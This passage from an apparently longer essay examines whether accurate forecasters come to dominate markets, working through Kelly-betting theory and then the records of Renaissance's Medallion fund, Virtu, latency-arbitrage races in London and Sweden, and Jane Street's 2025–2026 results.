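The time she needs varies widely with luck. A single event moves the logarithm up or down by about 0.015, more than a hundred times the average gain. She first reaches 99 percent within about 36,000 events in 5 percent of runs, and needs more than 155,000 in another 5 percent. The middle 90 percent of runs therefore take about 98 to 424 years at one event a day, or 36 to 155 days at a thousand a day. After 82,000 events, she still has about a one-in-seven chance of owning less than half the market.

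If the others believed the probability was 50.375 percent, the process would take four times as long, or nearly 900 years at one event a day, because growth depends on the square of the edge.

### Why the winner stops making money

Her share of the wealth keeps rising, but her profit does not. The price is the average belief weighted by wealth, so as she gets richer it approaches 50.75 cents, which is what she thinks the contract is worth. At that price she has no reason to bet. The table shows this progression in a market with $100 million in it. Growth is the average change in the logarithm of wealth.

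| Her share | Price of the yes contract | Her expected profit per event | Her growth per 1,000 events | The others' growth per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.01 cents | $221 | +0.110 | −0.002 |
| One third | 50.25 cents | $3,330 | +0.050 | −0.063 |
| 50% | 50.38 cents | $2,810 | +0.028 | −0.084 |
| 90% | 50.68 cents | $203 | +0.001 | −0.111 |
| 99% | 50.74 cents | $2 | +0.00001 | −0.112 |

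The better forecaster's profit in dollars is highest when she owns a third of the market. When she owns 99 percent, she makes two dollars per event on a fortune of $99 million. The gap between her growth rate and the others' is as large as ever, but only because their wealth is shrinking.

Since the traders only pass the same money around, someone who starts with 1 percent of it can multiply her wealth at most a hundredfold. Kelly's gambler, with the same edge and a bookmaker who kept offering even odds, would typically multiply his money 9,800 times over the same 82,000 bets. The calculation also overstates how well she would do, because it assumes that traders take prices as given and ignore the effect of their own orders, which is hardly credible for someone who owns a third of the market.

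Prices also end up only as accurate as the winner's beliefs. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when one trader ends up with all the wealth, opposite errors no longer cancel out in the price. Suppose the true probability is 50 percent and two equally rich groups believe 45 and 56 percent. The price starts at 50.5 cents, which is nearly right. But the first group is slightly closer to the truth, so it takes all the money, and the price settles at 45 cents. A newcomer with a more accurate forecast could then start taking the winner's wealth.

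### Where the theorem fails

The 1992 proof depended on the Kelly rule, which is to bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. If nobody bets this way, the richest traders are not necessarily the most accurate, as Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*. Later work relaxed this condition by letting traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet. Sandroni found that among equally patient traders, only those with correct expectations survive, provided the market has some to begin with. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this to complete markets in general, where survival depends on patience and beliefs but not on attitudes to risk, as long as the size of the economy stays within fixed bounds.

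Saving matters because wealth that a trader spends stops compounding. In the model with logarithmic traders, each has a survival index, $\ln\beta - I_q(p)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of wealth she leaves invested each round. Everyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything, so an accurate trader can lose to a less accurate one who spends less. In the example, the accurate trader's whole advantage is 0.0001125 per event. If there is one event a day, she cancels that advantage by spending about 4 percent of her wealth a year more than the others do. At a thousand events a day, she would have to spend more than 10 percent of her wealth every day to cancel it. Betting often therefore protects her against her own spending and against less accurate rivals who save more. Trading costs that fall more heavily on her than on others would have much the same effect as spending.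 In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), such cost differences are one of the two factors that decide whether less rational traders persist.

**Incomplete markets.** In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, which two traders buy from a third. One buyer knows that each dollar invested will return two, while the other is certain that it will return three and so saves more. The accurate buyer can't bet against the optimist, because no contract pays off when the optimist is wrong. The two buyers start with equal wealth, but after ten rounds the accurate one owns less than 2 percent of their combined wealth. If traders could buy a separate contract for each outcome, the optimist would lose his wealth instead.

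The example is contrived, as its inventors admit, but real markets are incomplete. People cannot buy contracts on most of the things they disagree about, such as whether a neighbour's business will do as well as he expects. Incompleteness does not always hurt accurate forecasters, though. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports Sandroni's observation that traders with correct expectations and the logarithmic utility of Kelly bettors still have an advantage in incomplete markets.

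**Wages and new money.** In the general versions of the theorem, traders receive new income in every period forever, but the worse forecasters still end up with nothing to spend. This can happen only because a complete market lets them sell claims on all their future income. The QuantEcon lecture assumes an enforcement procedure that makes them deliver what they promised. Real workers cannot sell forty years of wages in advance, so someone who has lost his savings can trade again next month with part of his salary. New traders also enter the market. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026) examines an economy in which traders die at a constant rate and people with randomly drawn beliefs replace them, so there are always some traders with inaccurate beliefs.

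New money limits the winner's share but also gives her a lasting income. Suppose outsiders who give every event a 50 percent chance bring in new money equal to 1 percent of the market's wealth each year. With one event a day, her share drifts toward about three quarters instead of one, and swings widely around that level. With a thousand events a day, she would own nearly everything, and her income would equal what the outsiders brought in. Better forecasts could not raise it further, because there would be nobody else to win from.

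Economic growth can also prevent this result. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that market selection holds if either the economy's resources or people's relative risk aversion is bounded, but that it does not extend far beyond these cases.

When traders bet against one another, staking too much is still worse than staking too little. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to betting the full amount on a belief somewhere between one's own and the market price, so a cautious trader who is right keeps gaining. But if the trader in the example bets as though the probability were 51.5 percent, her share of the wealth rises and falls without ever settling, because 51.5 is almost exactly as far from the truth as the 50 percent that others believe. A Kelly bettor can even overtake better forecasters if they stake their money badly.

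Some people are not trying to maximise growth. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) allows for traders who buy contracts on their preferred candidate regardless of the price. While their money lasts, they distort the price in proportion to the dollars they commit. Borovicka studies investors whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to postpone spending, a common assumption in research on asset prices. In many plausible settings, investors with less accurate beliefs survive alongside more accurate investors, and in some they come to dominate.

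### Rivals who learn

The example's least realistic assumption is that everyone else keeps estimating the probability at 50 percent through 82,000 events. Easley and colleagues let traders learn from results, and find that a trader survives only if his wealth never falls below a fixed fraction of any rival's. A trader who eventually learns the truth can still fail to meet this condition.

A trader who starts with a short list of possible probabilities, one of them correct, quickly identifies the correct one and keeps a lasting share of the market. If he has to estimate the probability from scratch, the ratio of a fully informed trader's wealth to his grows roughly as the square root of the number of events. His share still goes to zero, but far more slowly than that of a trader who never learns, whose share shrinks exponentially. A Bayesian trader whose list leaves out the true probability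 settles on the nearest wrong one, and his share goes to zero however small the error. Against a rival who knows the true probability, he can expect to keep a large share for a time inversely proportional to the square of his error.

The leader is vulnerable in the same way. If the true probability changes, a Bayesian who has become almost certain of the old value takes a long time to abandon it and loses money in the meantime. As a remedy, Easley and colleagues propose that the trader never let her confidence in any alternative fall too close to zero.

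If the others learn the true probability before she has taken their money, the transfer stops, because traders with identical beliefs have nothing to bet on. Each keeps the share they had at that moment. If everyone else discovers the 50.75 percent probability after ten years, the trader who started with 1 percent of the market would typically own about 1.5 percent by then if there was one event a day, but would have owned almost the whole market since the first year if there were a thousand.

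## The record of Renaissance's Medallion fund

Medallion reportedly has the same success rate as the trader who took over the simple market just described, and it makes far more than a thousand trades a day. Yet in more than three decades it has not come close to owning a market, though it has made its owners very rich. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that by 2016 the fund had earned about $55 billion in 28 years. That was about $10 billion more than the funds run by Ray Dalio and George Soros, in less time and with less capital.

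### From slower bets to short-term trades

Jim Simons was a mathematics professor and former code breaker who left academia in 1977 to trade commodities. At first he based his trades on fundamentals such as supply and demand, which he found gut-wrenching. He sought help from mathematicians he knew from code breaking and from Stony Brook University, among them Elwyn Berlekamp and Henry Laufer, and they gradually built statistical models of prices. Some models predicted that a price would keep moving in the same direction, and others that it would return to its usual level. Medallion opened in 1988 using both kinds of model. It gained 8.8 percent in its first year and lost 4.1 percent in its second.

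In 1989 Simons put Berlekamp in charge. Berlekamp was a game theorist with a deep understanding of the Kelly criterion, according to Monchau, who writes for the Swiss banking group Syz. Berlekamp and Laufer moved the fund away from longer-term bets, and in 1990, when it made only short-term trades, it returned 56 percent after fees. Berlekamp later said he had expected the models to improve but not to do as well as they did. He went back to teaching in 1991, and the fund earned between 34 and 39 percent in each of the next three years.

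A fund with a shorter horizon can make more bets with the same capital. A fund that holds each position for a day can use its money about 250 times a year, compared with about six times for one that holds each position for two months. If the forecasts are equally good and the bets are independent, Grinold's law implies that the daily fund's ratio of return to risk is about six and a half times as high. But the daily fund also pays trading costs about forty times as often, so it gains much more from a small saving on each trade.

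Some of the early opportunities were simple. One Renaissance scientist noticed that options and futures on the Standard & Poor's share index stopped trading 15 minutes apart, and the fund made money from the difference for a time. A former investor told Bloomberg that the markets were full of such oddities, and that together they earned the fund millions and later billions.

### Rebuilding the stock system

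In the early 1990s Medallion made almost all its money from futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Stocks offered many more separate things to forecast, but the firm's stock-trading system had always lost money. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who joined in 1993, eventually made it profitable. Both came from IBM, where they had built speech recognition and translation systems that learned from large amounts of text rather than from rules written by linguists.

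Brown recalled in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that the firm's stock strategy made money in a simulator, but the separate program that did the actual trading consistently lost money. When he had an improvement to add, he asked how his colleagues would make sure that the two programs gave the same answers. They said they would read over the code very carefully. Brown decided that this was the problem, since nobody can verify a complicated program just by reading it. He and Mercer rewrote the whole system, and by about 1996 they were in charge of trading stocks.

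Nick Patterson, the former code breaker who recruited the group from IBM, recalled that they needed four years to get the rewritten system working. The group also studied what it cost to execute orders and how far the fund's own trades moved prices, and checked that actual trades and profits matched the intended ones. These details matter a great deal when the edge is only a cent or two on the dollar.

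At the end of 2002, Brown and Mercer took over the trading of currencies, bonds, options and futures, planning to run all the trading with the code they had developed for stocks. By 2016, stocks brought in most of Medallion's profits.

### What the fund earned

The financial journalist Gregory Zuckerman published Medallion's yearly returns from 1988 to 2018 in his biography of Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). They average about 66 percent before fees and 39 percent after. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019), the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that, before fees, $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to $398,723,873 by the end of 2018, a compound rate of 63.3 percent a year. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) discusses Cornell's paper and other experts' replies.

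The compound rate is the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same final amount. It is always below the average when returns vary. A fund that gains 100 percent one year and 20 percent the next has an average return of 60 percent, but it has multiplied its money by 2.4, the same as two years at 55 percent. Medallion's average return was 66 percent, three percentage points above its compound rate. An investor who mistook that average for the compound rate would expect $100 to grow to about $670 million instead of $399 million. The three-point difference also implies that Medallion's yearly returns had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

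Fees make a much larger difference. Medallion has charged as much as 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of profits, more than twice what most hedge funds charge. In 2018 it made 76 percent before fees. Subtracting the 5 percent asset fee leaves 71 percent, and investors keep 56 percent of that, for a return of about 40 percent. The fund's first investors paid only 20 percent of profits, which is why the long-run average after fees is 39 percent rather than the 34 percent that the higher fees would have left. Fees also explain how the fund could have lost money in 1989 even though Whyte reports that it has never had a losing year before fees. If trading earned 1 percent that year, a fee of 5 percent of assets would have left investors down about 4 percent.

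| Investment, 1988 to 2018 | Compound return per year | What $100 became |
|---|---|---|
| American stock market | 10% | $1,910 |
| Stock market with perfect monthly timing | 30% | $331,288 |
| Medallion after fees | under 39% | under $3 million |
| Medallion before fees | 63.3% | $398.7 million |

The second row is Cornell's calculation for an imaginary investor who knows at the start of every month whether shares will beat Treasury bills, the American government's short-term debt, and puts all her money in whichever will do better. Her twelve forecasts a year are all correct, yet her money grows at less than half Medallion's rate before fees. The comparison is a little unfair to her because she never borrows. With perfect foresight, she could have borrowed huge sums and easily overtaken Medallion. Still, it shows how much a fund can earn from many slightly accurate forecasts.

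The difference between Medallion's returns before and after fees has mattered less to its investors since 2005, when Renaissance removed the last outsiders. Employees now pay the fees to a firm that they and their colleagues own.

Figures since 2018 are scattered. *The Medallion Fund Is Still Outperforming. Other Renaissance Funds Still Aren’t* (Celarier, 2021) reports that the fund gained almost 10 percent in the first quarter of 2021. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains* reports a 30 percent return for 2024, a figure Zuckerman had announced on LinkedIn. If that was after fees of 5 and 44 percent, trading earned about 59 percent, in line with earlier years. If it was before fees, investors received about 14 percent, and 2024 was one of the fund's worst years.

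### Slightly more often than not

The most reliable description of how Medallion makes this money is a written statement Renaissance gave the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was examining the firm's taxes in 2014. Renaissance said its predictions were profitable "only slightly more often than not". It made a very large number of them so that the small average gain became dependable, then used leverage to increase the gain.

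Mercer's figure of 50.75 percent is better known but rests on weaker evidence. The source is Zuckerman's book, where Mercer reportedly told a friend that the fund was right that often on its millions of trades, and that "you can make billions that way." Other writers now repeat the figure as if Mercer had said it publicly. It fits the firm's statement to the Senate, but nobody outside Renaissance knows which years or trades he meant. A success rate also measures the edge only if wins and losses are about the same size. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that Medallion is probably making small bets of roughly equal profitability, in which case the figure would be a fair guide.

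At a conference in 2013, Brown said Renaissance's researchers had found that the French stock market was less likely to rise when it was cloudy in Paris than when it was sunny. This was true only slightly more than half the time, and the signal never made much money. Brown explained that other traders would already have used up any signal that was both strong and sensible. Renaissance therefore had about 90 people with doctorates in mathematics and physics, and 10,000 processors, looking for large numbers of faint signals. Only a new signal adds to breadth, and Simons had said in 2000 that whenever someone proposed one, the firm asked whether it was really new or already part of something in the model.

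Medallion makes far fewer independent bets than trades. The subcommittee's report, *Abuse of Structured Financial Products* (2014), describes more than 100,000 trades a day, or at least 25 million a year. If each were an independent even-money bet with an edge of 1.5 cents on the dollar, the fund's information ratio would be about 75. Its actual ratio is about 2.2, based on an average return of 66 percent and a standard deviation of 30, and about 21,000 such bets a year would produce it. The swings from year to year may exaggerate the risk, since Bloomberg mentions a five-year period in which the fund never fell more than half a percent from its peak. But even if the true ratio were three times as high, it would take only about 190,000 independent bets, less than one percent of the trades. Most of the other trades must be parts of the same order, or different ways of betting on the same signal.

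Some of Medallion's forecasts extend beyond the next few moments. A source told Bloomberg that the fund holds positions for anywhere from seconds to seasons, while Zuckerman writes of positions lasting up to a week or two. Neither account gives the share of profit from each holding period. Medallion is still good evidence that a trader can do without forecasts of the distant future.

### Leverage and basket options

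Replying to Cornell's paper, Zuckerman called "ample and cheap leverage" an overlooked reason for the returns. He wrote that Renaissance could borrow so much on good terms because its results were so steady. The firm's filings with the US Department of Labor show leverage of four to five times capital in stock trading. At five times, a 66 percent return on capital requires the positions to earn only about 13 percent a year before interest, or 0.05 percent per trading day. This makes the record easier to believe, because the profit on each dollar of shares is not much higher than the stock market's average return.

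The subcommittee found that Medallion's leverage sometimes reached 20 to 1. An American stockbroker can normally lend a customer only half the price of the shares she buys, which limits her leverage to 2 to 1 at purchase. Medallion got more leverage through basket options. A bank bought a basket of shares in its own name and sold the fund an option, a contract whose value rose and fell with the basket. Renaissance decided which shares to buy and sell for the basket. For every dollar Medallion paid for the option, the bank could put up as much as 19 dollars of its own. An option's buyer cannot lose more than its price, so if the basket had fallen by more than 5 percent at 20 to 1 before anyone could sell, the bank would have borne the further losses.

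The options also lowered the investors' taxes. The United States taxes profits on investments held for more than a year at a lower rate. Medallion often held shares for only seconds, but it held the options for more than a year, so its investors paid the lower rate on the gains. The subcommittee calculated that Medallion made about $34 billion in profits through these options.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rejected this treatment, and the dispute lasted until September 2021, when Renaissance's executives agreed to a settlement. According to Reuters' *Renaissance executives agree to pay around $7 billion to settle tax dispute* (2021), the settlement could cost them as much as $7 billion and was one of the largest in the agency's history. Mercer, Brown and others who had sat on the firm's board had to pay tax, interest and penalties. Other investors had to pay 80 percent of the additional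 tax plus interest, according to Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes*, and Simons paid another $670 million to settle a related question about tax on dividends.

Medallion's published returns leave out investors' personal taxes, which can greatly reduce how much an investor has left to reinvest. An investor who earned 39 percent a year after fees for 20 years, and paid tax on each year's gain, would multiply her money about 228 times at a tax rate of 20 percent and about 67 times at 40 percent.

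Leverage also made mistakes in the model more dangerous. Medallion held large positions in internet shares when the dot-com boom ended in March 2000. Brown had trusted the model's positions despite a warning from the head of risk control. The fund then lost heavily on three successive days while Brown tried to find the cause. It recovered, and did so again in August 2007 after losing about a fifth of its value within days. A fund with 20 to 1 leverage throughout, and no bank to absorb the excess losses, would not have had time to recover from either episode.

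### Why $398.7 million is an index and not a fortune

Cornell's figure of $100 growing to $398.7 million compounds Medallion's annual returns as if an investor had paid no fees and kept all her profits in the fund. It is a good measure of how well the fund traded, but nobody made that much from a $100 investment, because investors could not reinvest all their profits.

Simons concluded early that too much money in the fund would reduce its returns. Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders in 1993. By 2016 it was limiting the fund to between $9 billion and $10 billion, about twice the limit of ten years earlier, and distributing the profits every six months. The fund's capital therefore grew only about 7 percent a year over a decade in which its trading typically earned more than 50 percent a year.

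Medallion's results from 2010 to 2018 show how much it paid out. The fund made at least 29 percent after fees in each of those nine years, yet its assets stayed at about $10 billion. If investors had left their profits in the fund, $10 billion growing at 29 percent a year would have become almost $100 billion. The fund has grown somewhat since then, managing about $15 billion in 2021, according to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*, and around $12 billion in 2024, according to Hedgeweek.

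Over longer periods, the difference between reinvesting profits and paying them out becomes absurd. If $10 billion had compounded at 63.3 percent for 20 years, it would have become

$$\$10\text{ billion} \times 1.633^{20} \approx \$180\text{ trillion},$$

or roughly six times what the American economy produces in a year. If the fund instead stays at $10 billion, earns an average of 66 percent and pays out everything it makes, its total profit over the same 20 years is $132 billion. That is an extraordinary sum for a firm with about 300 employees. It is also less than a thousandth of what compounding would have produced.

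Medallion is therefore dominant only in the weakest of the three senses distinguished at the beginning, since its percentage returns have exceeded its rivals' for more than thirty years. Its profits became the private wealth of the people who worked there. Bloomberg estimated Simons's fortune at $15.5 billion in 2016, when he still owned as much as half the firm. The recipients could invest their payouts elsewhere, but not at Medallion's rate of return. They did not act together politically, either. Mercer prominently backed Donald Trump, and Simons was a major donor to the Democrats.

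### How far to trust the record

Almost everything the public knows about Medallion's yearly returns comes from Zuckerman's book, which he had to write about an intensely private man. Other sources sometimes give different figures. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that the fund gained 25 percent after fees in 2016, while Zuckerman's table has 35.6 percent, a difference as large as the stock market's average annual return. Compounding also magnifies any error in the annual rate. If Medallion's true rate before fees had been 50 percent instead of 63.3, $100 would have become about $29 million, which is less than a tenth of Cornell's total but still thousands of times what the stock market returned.

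Official investigations make it very unlikely that the profits were invented. The Senate subcommittee, which had no reason to promote Renaissance, counted $34 billion in gains from the options, and the firm's executives are very unlikely to have agreed to pay billions of dollars in tax on money they never made. These sources confirm that the profits were enormous, but not the exact percentage return for each year, which also depends on how much capital the fund had at the time.

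Luck is another possible explanation, because there are thousands of hedge funds and people write books about the most successful ones. A long run of profitable years does not rule it out. A fund with a three-in-four chance of making money each year, about how often American shares rise, has roughly a one in 7,500 chance of doing so 31 years in a row, so one of many thousands of such funds might well manage it. The size of the returns is much harder to explain by luck. If a fund's true average annual return were 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average of 66 percent over 31 years would be more than ten standard errors above the true average.

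Even if Medallion's success is not due to luck, other firms with small edges may do much worse. Many quantitative funds have tried to match its returns and failed, and Whyte could not find an expert who knew of one that had done as well for as long. Renaissance's own funds for outside investors have earned far less. Medallion proves that such success is possible, but its record does not show how many equally clever people tried something similar and went out of business.

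Cornell found no convincing explanation for the record, and compared it to finding a Tyrannosaurus rex in his backyard. Other experts were less surprised. Harvey pointed to low trading costs, employees who stay so long that the firm's methods rarely reach competitors, and the firm's discipline in limiting the fund's size. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, thought that Cornell's disbelief came from the mistaken belief that investing is essentially a human activity.

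The most useful reply to Cornell's paper came from a hedge fund consultant, who told Whyte that Medallion is really a technology business, which needs some capital but not a lot, and in which a firm gains its edge by spending more on researchers, computers and data. If so, its percentage return is misleading. A plumber who earns $80,000 a year with $4,000 worth of tools makes 2,000 percent on his capital, but he could not make $1.6 million by buying twenty times as many tools. Medallion's return is high partly because Renaissance keeps the capital small. If the fund earned the same $6.6 billion a year on $100 billion instead of $10 billion, its return would be 6.6 percent instead of 66 percent.

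On this view, Medallion should be compared with high-frequency trading firms rather than ordinary investment funds. The consultant suggested Hudson River Trading as a comparison. The firm describes itself as first and foremost a mathematics and technology company, and in 2014 it accounted for about 5 percent of all share trading in the United States.

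## The record of high-frequency trading firms

High-frequency trading firms usually hold positions for even less time than Medallion does, and they make money in two main ways. As market makers, they earn the gap between buying and selling prices, which requires a forecast of the next few seconds. They also profit by reacting to public news microseconds before anyone else, which depends far more on speed than on prediction.

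### Earning the gap between two prices

For each stock, an exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Suppose a pension fund that needs cash sells 100 shares to a market maker at $10.00. If the market maker then sells them at $10.01, it makes one dollar.

The price may fall while the market maker waits for a buyer. It can hedge by selling futures on the whole market, but this won't help if the pension fund knew something bad about the company. If the market maker has to sell at $9.98, it loses two dollars, so it needs more than two good trades to make up for each bad one. It has to estimate the share's price over the next few seconds and change its offers before better-informed traders accept them.

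Traders who post offers to buy or sell shares have a tiny margin for error. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied trading in large companies on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. For every £10,000 of shares traded, those who had posted the offers gained an average of £3.27 compared with the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. But within ten seconds, the midpoint moved £3.62 against them, leaving a net loss of £0.35. Measured over one second, the average result was slightly positive.

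These averages combine trading during races, when firms compete to respond first to news, with all other trading. Firms whose offers were accepted lost £1.93 per £10,000 during races and made 15 pence per £10,000 the rest of the time.

### Reacting first

Economists call profiting from these races latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between a signal and a response. Suppose the price of futures on the main American share index jumps in Chicago. Shares in London that usually move with the index are now worth more, but offers posted on the London exchange before the jump are still at the old prices. If a share now worth £10.04 is still on sale for £10.01, the first firm to accept the offer gains three pence a share. Meanwhile, the market maker who posted the offer tries to cancel it.

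Every fast firm sees the same price jump and draws the same conclusion. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, so one firm gets the shares and the others learn they were too late. This would happen even if they all had identical equipment and saw the jump at the same instant. Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links between cities, undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, and sites next to the exchanges.

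The winner lost money in about a fifth of the London races when Aquilina and colleagues valued the shares a second later. Those odds are still much better than Medallion's 50.75 percent. But a firm that predicts the new price perfectly earns nothing if another firm's order arrives first.

Speed also helps market makers withdraw outdated offers. The six fastest firms in London tried to cancel in about 35 percent of races involving their own offers, compared with 8 percent for everyone else, so even the fastest firms usually failed to protect themselves this way.

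### Virtu's one losing day

The clearest record of a market maker's results is Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), which the American firm filed with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Virtu had only one losing day in the 1,278 trading days from January 2009 to February 2014. Finance Magnates' *Virtu Financial's IPO Becomes a Bright Spark in the Doom & Gloom* quotes the better-known figure of one in 1,238, which comes from the original filing a month earlier. When Virtu revived the postponed share sale in 2015, the count was one in 1,485, according to Melin's *The Secret Success Sauce Inside Virtu Financial's S-1 Filing*.

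Virtu's individual trades were far less reliable. In the first quarter of 2014, it made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6 percent of them were not profitable. In American shares, the figure was 48.0 percent. Some of the unprofitable trades may have broken even, so the firm's edge could be larger than it appears from these percentages.

Virtu's trading income in 2013, after fees and similar costs, was $414.5 million, or about $1.6 million per trading day. At 3.2 million trades a day, it earned an average of only about 50 cents per trade. But its daily totals were steady, falling between $1 million and $2 million on about four days in five.

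The filing's chart of daily results implies an average of about $1.5 million and a standard deviation of about $0.5 million, so a break-even day would be about three standard deviations below average. If daily results followed a bell curve, Virtu would lose money about one day in 740, or once or twice in the whole period, which is close to what happened. About 140,000 independent even-money bets a day, each with a 50.4 percent chance of winning, would produce results this steady. Virtu made more than twenty times as many trades, which implies that many of them won and lost together, as Medallion's did.

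Virtu wrote that it did not speculate or engage in "predictive, momentum and signal trading", and that it tried to hedge away the risk of price changes. Its computers froze any strategy whose revenue went outside preset limits, even if this meant missing profits in volatile markets. Virtu still had to judge the right price for the next moment, but it did not need to know whether shares would rise or fall that day.

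Fortune (2015) reported that critics of high-frequency trading saw the single losing day as evidence of an unfair advantage. The figures don't show whether the advantage was fair, but a small edge repeated often enough can produce such a record even if any single trade could lose money. The count of losing days also excludes salaries and other overheads. In 2013, Virtu had 151 employees and made a net profit of $182 million on revenue of $664.5 million.

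### Measuring the races

Races are hard to study because ordinary exchange records show only completed trades and the offers on the list, so they don't show who lost. Aquilina and colleagues got fuller records through the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange on trading in the shares of 350 large companies. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

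The researchers counted a race when at least two accounts acted on the same share at the same price, at least one was trying to accept an offer, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the first. To set this limit, they added the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they had observed from any trader, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

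A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel two or three kilometres. In about 4 percent of races, the firm whose message reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22 percent of its trading volume.

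The average race was worth about £2, and the roughly 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies were worth about £132,000 in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in all British share trading and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of London data using trading volumes and volatility, and it ignores differences in how countries organise their exchanges. It also depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Raising the limit from 50 microseconds to three milliseconds increases races' share of London volume from 10 to 44 percent and their worldwide value from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. None of these figures includes races in futures, bonds or currencies.

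### Why the fastest firms keep winning

Three firms won about 55 percent of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and six won 82 percent. The same six also accounted for 87 percent of the losses in those races, because they entered so many and usually lost to one another. On balance, they took money from slower firms that had posted offers.

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, found a similar pattern in Sweden. They studied 16 high-frequency firms that traded shares in 25 of the country's largest listed companies between 2010 and 2014. They measured each firm's speed by its shortest delays between having one of its own offers accepted and accepting someone else's.

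Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in trading revenue, after adjusting for differences in how they traded. The fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor, nearly five times as much. But the fastest firms did not reliably earn more per krona traded, which suggests that they were no better at judging prices. They earned more in total because they reached more opportunities first.

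Being faster than rivals mattered much more than being fast in absolute terms. The quickest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and firms traded more and more. Their average revenue hardly changed, so they were in effect spending more to compete for the same revenue.

Faster firms might also have been better managed, so Baron and colleagues looked at what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered quicker connections in 2011 and 2012. Firms that then moved up the speed ranking increased their revenue more than those that moved down. Only seven firms changed places, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

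The leaders' success also persisted. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically about 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as if three equal firms had shared all of it, even as new firms kept entering the market. These entrants tended to trade more slowly, earn less and leave sooner.

Winning these races requires a machine that can act without waiting for anyone's approval. A human trader acting on advice about the jump in Chicago would be thousands of times too slow, however accurate the advice.

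### Jane Street and the limits of revenue figures

The largest trading firms now earn far more than all the races in the world's share markets are worth. Jane Street, an American market maker that trades with its own money, had record trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). It beat its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase, by 11 percent, with 3,500 employees. It made another $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than its competitors Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026).

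Some of this revenue comes from investments that Jane Street has held for much longer than a market maker holds its stock. Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported that private companies and funds added about $830 million, or about 12 percent of trading revenue, in the third quarter of 2025. Most of this came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic, an AI company. Jane Street also invested early in CoreWeave, which runs data centres. Some of the remaining 88 percent may also have come from longer-term positions, because the firm can hold listed shares for weeks or months.

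In July 2026, Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, linked the loss to the firm's stake in a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI. The fund had borrowed to increase its bets and had to sell most of its shares when their prices collapsed. But Jane Street had also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI, according to *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The firm told employees in a memo that its losses came largely from the same trades that had done very well in the second quarter.

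The loss roughly indicates how large these positions had become. Sen reported that revenue for the year was still above $40 billion in mid-August, so the firm must have made more than $55 billion in the other months. Subtracting the first quarter's $16.1 billion leaves about $39 billion for the second quarter and the first half of August, roughly twice the first quarter's monthly pace. Much of the increase probably came from the positions that fell in July.

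A firm that only earned spreads and hedged its positions, as Virtu said it did, could hardly lose $15 billion in a month. Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street has since closed out much of its risk in the areas where it lost money. Citadel Securities concentrates more on market making to limit such swings, according to another Chinese report, 中财网's *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* (2026). Jane Street's record revenue is poor evidence of how much money short-range edges can make, because an unknown but apparently large part of that revenue depended on how prices moved over months.

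### A large share of a small business

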